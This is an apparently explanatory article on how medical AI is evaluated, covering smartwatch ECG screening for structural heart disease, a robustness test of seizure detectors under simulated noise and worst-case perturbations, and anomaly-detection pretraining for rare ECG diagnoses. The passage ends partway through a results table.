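### Twenty-one people with disease

The team presented its smartwatch test at the American Heart Association's annual meeting. Six hundred adults each recorded a 30-second ECG on a watch and had a heart ultrasound the same day. According to Particle.news' *Yale AI Uses Smartwatch ECGs to Detect Structural Heart Disease*, AUROC was 0.88 on the watch, compared with 0.92 for single-lead signals from hospital equipment. On the watch, sensitivity was 86%, specificity was 87%, and the negative predictive value (NPV) was 99%.

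Particle.news also gives the number of participants with disease: 15 with a low ejection fraction, five with severe valve disease and one with severe thickening. That makes 21, or 3.5% of 600, although the same summary puts the share at "about 5%". Taking 21 as correct, the published rates imply these results:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 75 | 93 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 504 | 507 |
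| Total | 21 | 579 | 600 |

The sensitivity of 86% therefore means that the program detected 18 of 21 ill participants. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 65% to 95%, so the program might miss anywhere from one ill person in 20 to about one in three. Even if 30 participants (5%) had been ill, the interval would start at about 70%.

The AUROC is uncertain for the same reason. With 21 ill people and 579 others, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.98 around 0.88. The hospital figure of 0.92 is well inside that interval, so using the watch may not have lowered the program's AUROC at all, or may have lowered it by much more than 0.04.

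The team had probably expected more cases. Aminorroaya, Dhingra and colleagues (2024), in *Study Protocol for the Artificial Intelligence-Driven Evaluation of Structural Heart Diseases*, set out a plan that closely matches the watch test. They intended to recruit 585 outpatients whose doctors had already referred them for an ultrasound, and expected 15.8% to have structural heart disease, which would have been about 92 people. (The protocol also expects valve disease alone in 18.5%, which can't be right, because a group of diseases can't be rarer than one of its members.)

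Two differences may explain much of the shortfall. The protocol counted moderate valve disease, but all five valve cases in the watch test were severe. The protocol also excluded anyone with a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, which people with weak hearts often have. At the protocol's predicted rate of 4.4%, 26 of the 600 participants would have had a low ejection fraction, but only 15 did.

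The narrower definition may also explain why the hospital AUROC of 0.92 is higher than the journal paper's 0.88. In an earlier analysis of hospital ECGs, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 when the team counted only severe valve disease, presumably because severe disease shows more clearly on an ECG.

### An NPV of 99% when few people are ill

The program had a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99%, meaning that 99% of the people it didn't flag were free of the diseases. A program that called everybody healthy would have an NPV of 96.5%, because 96.5% of all participants were free of the diseases. That NPV would fall to 95% if one participant in 20 was ill.

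The NPV is also a poor measure of how many ill people the program misses. If the program's true sensitivity were only 65%, the bottom of the interval, it would miss about seven of the 21 ill people instead of three, but the NPV would be 98.6%, which still rounds to 99%.

Comparing the risk before and after the test is more informative. A negative result lowered a participant's chance of disease from 3.5% to 0.6%. That reduction, to about a sixth, is useful, but the estimate rests on just three missed cases. A positive result raised the chance to 19%, so about five people would need an ultrasound for each case of disease found. Some of the four without it may be at higher risk later. Among hospital patients and British volunteers without structural heart disease, those with high ADAPT-HEART scores were 2.8 to 5.7 times as likely to develop it.

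If 15.8% of patients had the disease, the proportion expected in the protocol, and the error rates stayed the same, the negative predictive value would fall to 97% and the positive predictive value would rise to 55%.

Some news reports confused the measures. HealthDay wrote that the program was 99% accurate at "ruling out people who didn't have heart disease". Most readers would take this to mean that it correctly clears 99 of every 100 healthy people, but that measure, specificity, was 87%. The program gave about 75 false alarms among the 579 participants without disease, compared with the six or so expected at 99% specificity.

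Eastern Eye reported "92% accuracy overall", but that figure is the AUROC from hospital equipment, not the share of correct answers. On the watch, about 87% of answers were correct, lower than the 96.5% for a program that labels everyone healthy.

### Traces that a device declines to classify

Many consumer devices check a recording's quality before interpreting it and may report that it is inconclusive. Published sensitivity and specificity often exclude these recordings. Khunte and colleagues cite WATCH AF, a 2019 trial of smartwatch screening for atrial fibrillation, which excluded 22% of patients for poor signal quality. That watch measured the pulse with a light sensor, so the figure isn't an ECG rate, but it shows how large the excluded group can be.

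To see the effect, imagine 1,000 people, 100 of whom have atrial fibrillation. The device can't read 22% of the recordings in either group, which leaves 78 people with the condition and 702 without it. It classifies 95% of these correctly, so it flags 74 of the 78 and leaves 667 of the 702 unflagged. Its sensitivity and specificity then depend on what the tester does with the other 220 people:

| Treatment of unreadable recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
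|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% (74/78) | 95% (667/702) |
| Count them all as errors | 74% (74/100) | 74% (667/900) |
| Count them as "no alarm" | 74% (74/100) | 96% (865/900) |
| Count them as alarms | 96% (96/100) | 74% (667/900) |

The right choice depends on what happens to patients with unreadable recordings. If the clinic gives them all a standard ECG, the last row applies, and the clinic performs 198 extra ECGs on people without atrial fibrillation. If nobody follows them up, the third row applies, and 22 people with atrial fibrillation go undiagnosed because of poor recordings.

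If the first recording is unreadable, a second may work. If poor recordings were due to chance alone, only about 5% of people would fail twice in a row, but someone with a tremor or very dry skin may fail every time. Khunte and colleagues also warn that community screening programmes may be unable to collect several ECGs from each person.

The example also assumes that illness doesn't affect readability. Suppose the device can't read 40 of the 100 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 180 of the other 900. The total is still 220, and the device's sensitivity on the recordings it can read is still 95%, but it finds only 57 of the 100 people with the condition. This could happen in practice because some devices don't classify recordings with a very fast heart rate, which is common in atrial fibrillation.

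Leaving out unreadable recordings can also distort comparisons between devices, because a device scores better if it gives no result for the difficult ones. The BASEL Wearable Study tested how well five consumer devices detect atrial fibrillation, and Khunte and colleagues cite it as evidence that signal quality varies significantly between manufacturers. A fair comparison needs the number of unreadable recordings for each device, counted separately for people with and without atrial fibrillation.

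Software that reads more recordings can look worse than the software it replaces. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws*, reports that a program from the Belfast company PulseAI produced 92% fewer inconclusive readings than the Apple Watch's software and detected atrial fibrillation with higher sensitivity. In the first example, a 92% reduction would leave 18 unreadable recordings instead of 220. If the new software classified only 70% of the newly readable recordings correctly because they are noisy, it would still find 88 of the 100 people with the condition instead of 74. But with unreadable recordings left out, measured sensitivity would fall from 95% to 90%.

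Developers of programs that screen for structural heart disease must also choose whether to discard poor recordings. Khunte and colleagues note that earlier models for detecting weak pumping worked on wearable ECGs when software selected the best recordings, but did worse on the full set. They designed their own model to avoid discarding recordings.

The watch protocol allowed for poor-quality data from 5% of participants, far below the 22% in WATCH AF. This seems reasonable because a coordinator would show each person how to make the recording, but 5% of 600 is still 30 people, more than the number with disease. If the results had left out two people with disease because their recordings were unreadable, counting them as missed cases would lower sensitivity from 86% (18 of 21) to 78% (18 of 23).

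The protocol specified multiple imputation for missing data, which fills each gap with several plausible values estimated from the other participants' data. This can reduce bias in a study's averages, but it doesn't help someone whose watch produced no usable ECG. A clinic would also need to know how often that happened.

### Comparing the watch with simulated noise

The heaviest handheld noise lowered the 2023 noise-trained model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. The newer program's AUROC was 0.04 lower on the watch than on hospital equipment. It is tempting to conclude that the simulation predicted the real loss, but the wide interval around 0.88 makes the agreement weak evidence. The hospital and watch tests also differed in several ways besides noise:

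| | Hospital ECGs | Watch ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Patients whose records contained an ECG and an ultrasound | Volunteers, probably all outpatients without pacemakers or defibrillators |
| Gap between ECG and ultrasound | Up to 30 days | Same day |
| Length of recording | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Contact with the skin | Adhesive electrodes | Dry metal |
| Filtering | Hospital machine | Watch |

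Some of these differences would improve the program's results on the watch. A same-day ultrasound is more likely to show the heart as it was during the ECG, and a longer recording contains more heartbeats. Other differences would lower its results, since outpatients with disease may have milder cases that are harder to detect. The program may also have changed, since the training set reported by Particle.news (266,054 ECGs from 110,006 patients) doesn't match the one in the journal paper. The loss of 0.04 combines all these effects, so the part caused by noise could be larger or smaller than 0.04.

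The 2023 model trained without added noise fell to an AUROC of 0.72 under handheld noise, so a program built from hospital ECGs might have done as badly on a real watch. The lower limit of 0.78 in the smartwatch test makes that unlikely for this program, at least when someone supervises the recording. But the published results include no version trained without noise, so we can't tell whether the noise training made the difference or the watch recordings were simply clean.

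It is also unclear whether an alarm threshold set on hospital ECGs would suit the watch. In the earlier hospital analysis, which used the broader definition of disease, a threshold chosen for 90% sensitivity gave a specificity of only 62%, compared with 87% on the watch. The watch's specificity is also higher than its AUROC of 0.88 would suggest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC and the watch's sensitivity of 86% would imply a specificity of about 72%.

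With so few ill people, chance could explain the difference. The team might also have chosen the threshold after seeing the watch results, which would make sensitivity and specificity look better than they would be for new patients. Particle.news doesn't report how they set it. If they chose it afterwards, we can't tell from the absence of excessive alarms whether the hospital threshold would have worked.

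Newer models don't yet fill this gap. *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* (Brown, 2026) describes a Yale program trained on 194,551 pairs of ECGs and ultrasound reports. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 for structural heart disease, again on lead I from hospital machines.

A better test would record hospital and wearable ECGs from the same people. Tundra Space's *Prospective Evaluation of AI-ECG for SHD Detection* lists an Imperial College London study that is recruiting adults to have an ultrasound, a standard twelve-lead ECG and recordings from portable or wearable devices. If the researchers run the same program on lead I from both kinds of equipment, with one fixed threshold, differences between patients can't explain a change in the results. They could also have participants repeat the watch recording while moving, to separate noise from the effects of the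 device's electrodes and filters.

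## Seizure detectors under 36 kinds of corruption

The smartwatch result mixed the effect of noise with differences in patients, devices and recording length. RobustSeiz, a September 2026 set of tests for seizure detectors, separates such causes by changing one thing at a time in EEGs in which experts have marked the seizures. Mohammadi and Zarei used it to test four detectors on clean recordings and then under each of 36 kinds of corruption.

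### Four detectors, three datasets

A seizure detector receives hours or days of EEG and marks when each seizure starts and ends. The four in the study work quite differently:

- SeizureTransformer is a large network (44.1 million adjustable parameters) that scores every sample of the recording. As *Large EEG-U-Transformer for Time-Step Level Detection Without Pre-Training* (2025) explains, the program then applies a threshold, smooths the result and deletes very short events.
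- EEGNet has only 1,649 parameters. Mohammadi and Zarei trained this version themselves.
- EEGWaveNet consists of five small networks that vote.
- EventNet predicts the centre and length of each seizure directly.

The recordings come from three public datasets. The test portion of TUSZ, from Temple University Hospital, has 43 patients, 128 hours of EEG and 340 seizures. Siena has 14 patients, 141 hours and 47 seizures. CHB-MIT, a collection of children's EEGs, has 23 patients, 983 hours and 200 seizures.

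The researchers tested a detector on a dataset only if nobody had used those recordings to train or tune it. The dataset's electrode signals also had to match the detector's input. Some detectors take the voltage at each electrode, while others take the difference between neighbouring electrodes. Software can calculate the differences from the voltages but not the reverse, because adding the same amount to every electrode in a chain leaves the differences unchanged. Eight detector-dataset pairs met both rules, so 36 corruptions gave 288 tests.

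Seventeen of the corruptions imitate recording conditions, such as a narrower filter, two detached electrodes, a low sampling rate or poor electrode contact. Thirteen are kinds of noise, including random noise, mains hum and sudden spikes. All 30 alter the recording before the detector filters or rescales it. The other six are worst-case changes, which the software calculates for each detector and applies to the preprocessed signal just before it enters the network.

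### Scoring a continuous recording

The study reports false alarms per 24 hours instead of specificity, because a day of EEG doesn't contain a countable number of "non-seizures". A detection counts as correct if any part of it falls between 30 seconds before a marked seizure starts and 60 seconds after it ends. The scoring software joins events less than 90 seconds apart and splits events longer than five minutes.

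On clean TUSZ recordings, SeizureTransformer found 195 of the 340 seizures, for a sensitivity of 0.57. It raised 16.7 false alarms per 24 hours, or about 89 over the 128 hours. Its positive predictive value was therefore 195/(195 + 89) = 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.62.

| Detector and dataset | Sensitivity | False alarms per 24 hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet, TUSZ | 0.64 | 11 | 0.71 |
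| SeizureTransformer, TUSZ | 0.57 | 17 | 0.62 |
| EEGNet, TUSZ | 0.58 | 28 | 0.57 |
| EEGWaveNet, TUSZ | 0.47 | 74 | 0.36 |
| EEGNet, Siena | 0.66 | 7 | 0.51 |
| EventNet, Siena | 0.55 | 7 | 0.46 |
| EEGWaveNet, Siena | 0.77 | 140 | 0.08 |
| EEGNet, CHB-MIT | 0.76 | 74 | 0.09 |

The researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling whole patients. For TUSZ, they drew 43 patients at random from the 43, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

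Each draw used the same patients for the clean and corrupted recordings, which cancels much of the variation between patients. SeizureTransformer's clean F1 of 0.62 has a wide interval, from 0.46 to 0.73. An extra filter (0.5 to 40 hertz) lowered F1 by 0.07, and the interval for that drop is narrower, from 0.03 to 0.11.

The researchers called a loss material if F1 fell by at least 0.02 and the whole interval for the change was below zero. They did not correct for running so many tests. If no corruption had any effect, about seven of the 288 intervals (2.5%) would lie below zero by chance.

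### Eighty-nine material losses

The actual number was 89, far more than chance would produce.

| Kind of corruption | Tests | Material losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions | 136 | 34 | 25% |
| Noise | 104 | 23 | 22% |
| Worst-case changes | 48 | 32 | 67% |
| All | 288 | 89 | 31% |

The overall share depends on which corruptions are included. It drops to 24% without the worst-case changes, which would never occur by accident in a hospital. Six of the 36 corruptions changed every pair's F1 by less than 0.02, and including more corruptions this mild would have lowered the share further.

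The floor effect hides some of the harm, because a detector with a low starting F1 has little room to fall. EEGWaveNet on Siena started at 0.08 and had only three material losses in 36 tests. A serious failure can even raise a low F1. On CHB-MIT, simulated poor contact cut EEGNet's sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.40, but its F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.11 because false alarms fell from 74 to 28 a day. Excluding these two detector-dataset pairs, the only ones that started below 0.10, raises the share of material losses to 37%.

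Mohammadi and Zarei's conclusion that robustness was independent of clean accuracy goes a little beyond their evidence. They compared each pair's clean F1 with its lowest F1 under the 30 ordinary corruptions and found a rank correlation of 0.50 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). With only eight pairs, a correlation of that size could arise by chance, or the true correlation could be strong. Replacing the lowest F1 with the largest loss in F1 gives a correlation of about 0.7 from the published figures, so the more accurate pairs tended to lose more. The floor effect explains at least part of that.

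The results on TUSZ are easier to interpret because all four detectors analysed the same recordings. EventNet scored highest both on clean recordings and under its most harmful ordinary corruption (0.38). EEGWaveNet scored lowest on clean recordings but fell only to 0.26 under its most harmful one, while SeizureTransformer fell to 0.10 and EEGNet to 0.06. Clean accuracy would have been a poor way to choose among those three for a ward with bad electrode contact.

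### A detector that goes quiet

The software imitates poor contact by adding slow random noise, mostly below 1 hertz, to every channel. The table shows its effect on SeizureTransformer.

| Peak noise (microvolts) | Sensitivity | False alarms per 24 hours | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.57 | 16.7 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
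| 200 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

At 200 microvolts, the detector found 19 of 340 seizures, and false alarms fell to 4% of the rate on clean recordings. This failure would be easy to miss, because most of the remaining alarms would be correct and the detector would seem to have improved.

The count of 89 leaves out some failures of this kind. At 50 microvolts, SeizureTransformer lost about 30% of its detections, but F1 fell by only 0.07 because false alarms fell too. The interval for the drop in F1 included zero, so the study didn't count it as material.

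The noise was also in every channel for the whole recording. Real electrodes usually dry out or loosen a few at a time, so the sensitivity of 0.06 applies to an unusually bad recording.

### How rescaling shrinks a seizure

Mohammadi and Zarei trace the silent failure to a routine preprocessing step. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording, so that recordings of different strengths reach the network at a similar scale.

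Call the brain signal in one channel s and the noise n, with standard deviations σₛ and σₙ. On a clean recording, the network receives s/σₛ. If the noise is independent of the brain signal, their variances add, and the network receives

(s + n) / √(σₛ² + σₙ²)

The brain signal is now smaller than in the clean recording by the factor

g = σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₙ²) = (1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)^(−1/2)

After this division, the detector filters out frequencies below 0.5 hertz, which removes most of the slow noise but leaves the brain signal shrunken.

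In twelve TUSZ recordings with noise of 200 microvolts, the median value of g for SeizureTransformer was 0.27. Rearranging the formula gives σₙ²/σₛ² = 1/0.27² − 1 ≈ 12.7, so the noise had about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the brain signal. For example, if the EEG in a channel has a standard deviation of 15 microvolts and the noise 54, the combined signal has a standard deviation of 56. A seizure wave 60 microvolts high would then reach the network at a height of 60/15 = 4.0 from the clean recording, but only 60/56 = 1.1 from the noisy one. False alarms disappear too because the harmless activity that caused them shrinks by the same factor.

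| Peak noise (microvolts) | SeizureTransformer: g | Change in sensitivity | EEGNet: g | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.74 | −0.18 | 0.51 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 0.49 | −0.38 | 0.28 | −0.50 |
| 200 | 0.27 | −0.52 | 0.15 | −0.55 |

The two detectors lost almost the same sensitivity at similar values of g (0.52 at g = 0.27 and 0.50 at g = 0.28), which fits the explanation well.

Another result suggests that shrinkage isn't the whole cause. One corruption adds a 50 microvolt sine wave at 0.2 hertz, which has a standard deviation of 35 microvolts. Contact noise with a peak of 100 microvolts has a standard deviation several times smaller than its peak, so the sine wave should shrink the brain signal at least as much. Yet SeizureTransformer's sensitivity fell to only 0.53 with the sine wave, but to 0.19 with the contact noise. The filter removes almost all of a 0.2 hertz wave,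 but it lets through the part of the contact noise above 0.5 hertz, which probably caused much of the drop in sensitivity. However, the sine wave did cut false alarms from 16.7 to 3.2 a day, as shrinkage would.

EventNet doesn't rescale its input, yet its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24 at 200 microvolts. Mohammadi and Zarei accept that strong slow noise harms detection in other ways too. A direct test of the effect of rescaling would be to multiply the rescaled signal from clean recordings by 0.27, without adding noise, and count the seizures the detector still finds.

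The researchers recommend filtering before rescaling, but EEGNet already does this and lost more sensitivity than SeizureTransformer at every noise level. Its filter starts at 0.5 hertz, so some of the noise passes through and inflates the standard deviation. A higher cutoff would remove more of the noise, but also some slow brain activity. EEGNet also uses differences between neighbouring electrodes, which cancels the brain activity they share but leaves the independent noise from both.

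They also suggest measuring the spread of each channel with a statistic that extreme values hardly affect. This would help with brief bursts of noise, but not much when the noise lasts for the whole recording, as it did in this test.

### When false alarms multiply

Rescaling can probably also cause the opposite failure. An extra filter that kept only 1 to 40 hertz raised SeizureTransformer's sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also raised false alarms from 17 to 88 a day. The filter removes slow activity before the detector divides the signal by its standard deviation, so the divisor is smaller and the remaining activity is enlarged when it reaches the network. A hospital could cause this by changing one setting on its recorder, and the trace would look cleaner.

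EventNet produced too many false alarms for a different reason. It takes the raw voltages without filtering them, so interference that its network can't handle gets through. On Siena, random noise at 5 dB raised its false alarms from 7 to 117 a day, and F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.08 although sensitivity rose slightly. The heart-failure model from Yale also gave many more false positives when its specificity fell sharply. On TUSZ, the same noise raised EventNet's false alarms only from 11 to 27 a day, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the recordings.

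Filtering the ordinary Siena recordings, with no added noise, to keep only 0.5 to 40 hertz raised EventNet's F1 from 0.46 to 0.61 and cut false alarms by 41%. Frequencies outside that range therefore caused part of its weakness on that dataset.

Other failures also matched gaps in preprocessing. Apart from the two detectors that use differences between electrodes, only EventNet had a large drop in sensitivity under strong mains hum on TUSZ, from 0.64 to 0.49. Of the three detectors that filter their input, only EEGWaveNet lets slow drift through, and it was the only detector with a material loss under the 0.2 hertz wave.

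Each detector tended to be vulnerable to the same corruptions on different datasets. The researchers ranked the 36 corruptions by the harm they did to each detector on TUSZ and on Siena. The two rankings correlated at 0.86 for EEGNet and 0.74 for EventNet, but only 0.42 for EEGWaveNet. Correlations between different detectors' rankings on TUSZ ranged from 0.15 to 0.71. A developer can therefore use one dataset to learn which corruptions to worry about, but has to test each detector separately.

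### Alarms that come late

Doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency once it has lasted five minutes, so an extra minute's delay in detection uses up a fifth of that time. On clean recordings, three of the detectors typically raised the alarm 8 to 26 seconds after the marked start. EventNet usually raised it before the marked start, because it estimates a seizure's midpoint and duration.

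The largest added delay was 62 seconds, when a worst-case change raised SeizureTransformer's median detection delay from 9 to 71 seconds. The change was meant to suppress detections and cut them from 195 to about 35, but it also tripled false alarms to 50 a day. For a 90-second seizure, the scoring rule accepts any alarm within a three-minute window. If 50 alarms were scattered at random over a day, the chance of at least one falling in such a window would be about one in ten, close to the detector's remaining sensitivity of 0.11. Some of the late detections may therefore have been coincidences.

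Contact noise gives a more realistic figure. At 200 microvolts, it increased EEGNet's median delay by 24 seconds, from 13 to 37, while the detector raised only about one false alarm a day. But only ten detections remained out of 196. The two medians also describe different sets of seizures, so the detector may have found the same seizures later or missed the ones it used to find quickly.

Frequent false alarms made detections look early. Under the strongest worst-case change designed to trigger alarms, EEGNet detected all 200 seizures in CHB-MIT, 96% of them before they began, but it also raised 282 false alarms a day. The scoring software splits long events into five-minute pieces, so a continuous alarm would count as 288 events a day. EEGNet's true and false alarms together came to about 286 a day, so it was evidently in alarm almost all the time.

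### Certainty that rises as detection fails

A program could protect patients by warning staff when it becomes unsure. The study tested one common measure of certainty, which relies on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stays on during use, repeated runs on the same EEG give slightly different answers. The researchers ran each recording five times and took φ, the share of runs that called a given moment a seizure. They defined certainty as

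c = |2φ − 1|

Certainty is 1 if all five runs agree and 0.2 if they split three to two. Only SeizureTransformer and EEGNet use dropout, so four pairs of detector and dataset remained.

These pairs had 53 material losses of F1. Certainty fell significantly in 13 of them, stayed about the same in 17 and rose in 23. It mostly fell when a corruption removed frequencies or detail from the signal, and mostly rose when noise or a lost electrode stopped the detector from reporting seizures. At 200 microvolts of contact noise on TUSZ, EEGNet's F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.06 while its certainty rose slightly, from 0.996 to 0.999.

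The certainty measure was bound to rise because it averages over the whole recording, and most of a recording contains no seizure. A detector that no longer detects anything outputs "no seizure" in all five runs, which counts as perfect agreement. Averaging only over the marked seizures didn't help, since certainty rose there too, by up to 0.07. That average also couldn't be computed in practice, where the seizures wouldn't be marked in advance.

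Certainty also failed to filter out ordinary false alarms, since EEGNet's five runs agreed on nearly all of them on clean recordings. The measurements are rough, with five runs and ten patients per dataset, but they give no reason to rely on low certainty as a warning of errors.

### What a worst-case change measures

The worst-case changes move each recording a small distance towards the boundary between alarm and no alarm. If the detector's answer flips, the original recording was close to that boundary.

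The direction of a change to the recording matters far more than its size. One minute of EEG from 19 electrodes contains about 290,000 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is their sum. If every number shifts slightly in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up. If the shifts are random, most of them cancel, and the total effect is typically about 540 times smaller (the square root of 290,000). Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why they can withstand plenty of random noise and still fail after a tiny coordinated change.

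A worst-case change of 5% of each channel's standard deviation lowered F1 on TUSZ by up to 0.56 for SeizureTransformer and 0.53 for EEGNet. Random noise at 20 dB has four times the power of that change, but it lowered no detector's F1 by more than 0.03. Natural noise would almost never match the worst-case change, so the losses from that change don't predict how the detectors would perform on a ward.

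Han, Hu and colleagues had found the same weakness in ECG classifiers some years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019; journal version 2020), they tested a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting abnormal rhythms in single-lead ECGs. Standard worst-case methods put small square steps into the trace that no heart would produce, so the team smoothed the changes. The network then misclassified 74% of the test ECGs it had previously got right.

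Two specialists compared 250 altered ECGs with the originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same diagnosis. They correctly picked out the original from a pair 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The network therefore misclassified ECGs that specialists could still read correctly. Han and colleagues also added small random changes to altered ECGs and found that most still fooled the network. This suggests that the harmful changes fill whole regions around a recording, but the test didn't measure how often natural noise would reach one.

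A small loss in the test is weaker evidence of robustness than a large loss is of vulnerability, since a single step may miss the most harmful change. Mohammadi and Zarei postponed a method that recalculates the direction after each step because it needed about eight times as much computation. EEGWaveNet lost at most 0.14, perhaps because its five networks vote. The software can't calculate a direction from a vote, so it uses the networks' average score and may pick the wrong direction.

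### Lost electrodes and foundation models

The study covers four detectors and no foundation models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, May 2026) tested six EEG foundation models and an EEGNet on ten datasets. Most of the datasets were for tasks such as recognising imagined movements, and only Siena covered seizures. One model failed to learn nearly every task, and the team left it out of the noise tests. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across classes.

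No model was best under every corruption. With random noise at −5 dB, the BrainOmni model lost 6.3 percentage points, compared with 11.9 to 20.1 for the others. But when the team set about half the channels to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points. When they instead removed the same proportion of channels from its input, it lost only 2.4. Most of the 12.8-point loss therefore came from the zeroed channels themselves, which BrainOmni apparently processed as real signals.

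Similarly, blanking two electrodes at the back of the head cut the seizure detector EEGNet's sensitivity on TUSZ from 0.58 to 0.31. SeizureTransformer's sensitivity did not fall on the same recordings (0.57 before, 0.59 after), so the other electrodes still carried enough information to detect seizures about as well as before. EEGNet needs a fixed set of channels and can't leave two out, but a program could estimate the missing signals from neighbouring electrodes.

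The ability to accept any set of channels may be an advantage more generally. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 foundation models and found that those with this ability scored higher with most electrode arrangements.

Širca and colleagues point out that their artificial noise doesn't represent muscle activity, eye movements or electrodes that shift. The 36 corruptions in RobustSeiz have the same limitation. Mohammadi and Zarei chose the type and strength of each corruption from general knowledge of EEG equipment instead of measuring real disturbances, so it is unknown how often any of them would occur in a hospital. An EEG counterpart to the recorded noise in the MIT-BIH database would make such tests more convincing.

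### How the detectors did in a new hospital

Seizure detectors can struggle with recordings from an unfamiliar hospital even without added noise. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 28 algorithms analysed 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. The developers never saw the recordings. SeizureTransformer won with an F1 of 0.32 (sensitivity 0.37, positive predictive value 0.29). Nearly all the developers had reported much higher scores on data they had chosen themselves.

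Three of the four detectors appear in both studies:

| Detector | F1 on clean TUSZ recordings | F1 in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| EventNet | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The two columns use different averages, which accounts for some of the gap. Mohammadi and Zarei combine the results from all patients before calculating F1, while the competition calculated F1 for each patient and then averaged. Suppose a detector finds all 18 seizures in one patient, misses both seizures in another and raises no false alarms. Its F1 is 0.95 by the first method and 0.50 by the second. The different averages do not as easily explain why EventNet was ahead of SeizureTransformer on TUSZ but far behind it in Denmark.

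Noise in the Danish recordings was probably not the main reason for the false alarms. If certain disturbances resembled seizures closely enough to trigger any algorithm, many of the algorithms would have raised false alarms at the same moments. But 91% of the false detections were each shared by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms. This fits the finding that each detector has its own weak points.

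Seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms found lasted a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three-quarters found. In 15 of the 65 patients, all five leading algorithms scored an F1 of zero. Dan and colleagues suspect that these patients' seizures have electrical patterns that none of the algorithms had learned. Adding noise to these patients' recordings would not show whether noise makes the five algorithms miss seizures, because they already miss all of them without it.

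## Anomaly detectors and rare heart conditions

Rare heart conditions pose the same difficulty as the unfamiliar seizures in the Danish patients, because even a large hospital may record only a handful of examples in ten years. Anomaly detectors avoid this shortage because they are trained only on normal recordings, but they may flag noise as disease.

*Self-supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining Enhances Long-tail ECG Diagnosis* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 1,089,367 ECGs from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, dated 2012 to 2021. The collection is called ECG-LT, for "long tail". Cardiologists had labelled the ECGs with 116 types, including "normal". Of these, 37 occur more than 2,500 times, 43 occur fewer than 400 times and the other 36 fall in between. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (Huang,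 Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added ECGs from a second Shanghai hospital and comparisons with other methods. Its main ECG-LT results are identical to those of the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm them.

Both studies trained on ECGs up to 2020 and tested on the 189,440 from 2021. Neither reports keeping each patient's ECGs in only one of the two sets. About 4% of the training ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, but only 95 of the test ECGs (about 0.05%) did. A change in labelling or selection seems a more likely explanation than a change in the patients.

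### Learning to restore a normal ECG

The detector learns from normal ECGs in five steps:

1. The software filters the recording, finds the tall peak of each QRS complex and cuts out the individual heartbeats.
2. It hides scattered pieces of the whole recording and one continuous stretch of a randomly chosen beat.
3. Two networks extract features from what remains, one from the recording and one from the beat. The software combines the features, and two more networks fill in the missing parts.
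4. Another network restores the recording from those features and a smoothed outline of its rises and falls.
5. A last network predicts the patient's age, sex, heart rate and the standard ECG intervals.

Masking parts of the signal improved anomaly detection the most. A plain restoration network had an AUROC of 0.78 for telling normal from abnormal ECGs. Adding masking raised this to 0.88, and the remaining steps raised it to 0.91. Without masking, a network can probably learn to copy its input, including any abnormalities.

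For each point x, the network produces a restored value x̂ and an uncertainty σ. Training minimises

(x − x̂)²/σ + log σ

For a given error, this expression is smallest when σ = (x − x̂)². The network therefore learns to match σ to the squared error expected at that point, and an error counts for more where restoration is normally easy.

To score a new ECG, the software calculates

(x − x̂)²/σ + (x − x̂ₜ)²

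at every point, where x̂ₜ is the value restored from the smoothed outline. It adds the first term again for each separate heartbeat, then averages over all points. A high average means that the ECG is unlike the normal ones.

Used on its own, this detector would raise many false alarms. When Jiang and colleagues fixed its sensitivity at 90%, 75.6% of its alarms were correct in a test set where half the ECGs were abnormal. That implies false alarms for about 29% of the normal ECGs, or 27,600 in the test year.

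### From restoration to diagnosis

A restoration error doesn't show which disease a patient has, so the researchers attached a classifier to the detector. The classifier uses the features extracted for restoration to estimate the probability of each condition. During training, it gives more weight to the conditions that are present and ignores those it can already rule out easily, so that the many easy negatives don't outweigh a condition with 20 examples.

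The researchers either froze the pretrained detector and trained only the classifier, or trained both together. The second method worked better:

| Test group | ECGs | Training | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 183,810 | No pretraining | 0.940 | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| | | Trained together | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.913 |
| Uncommon | 5,253 | No pretraining | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
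| | | Trained together | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.938 |
| Rare | 386 | No pretraining | 0.858 | 0.876 | 0.762 |
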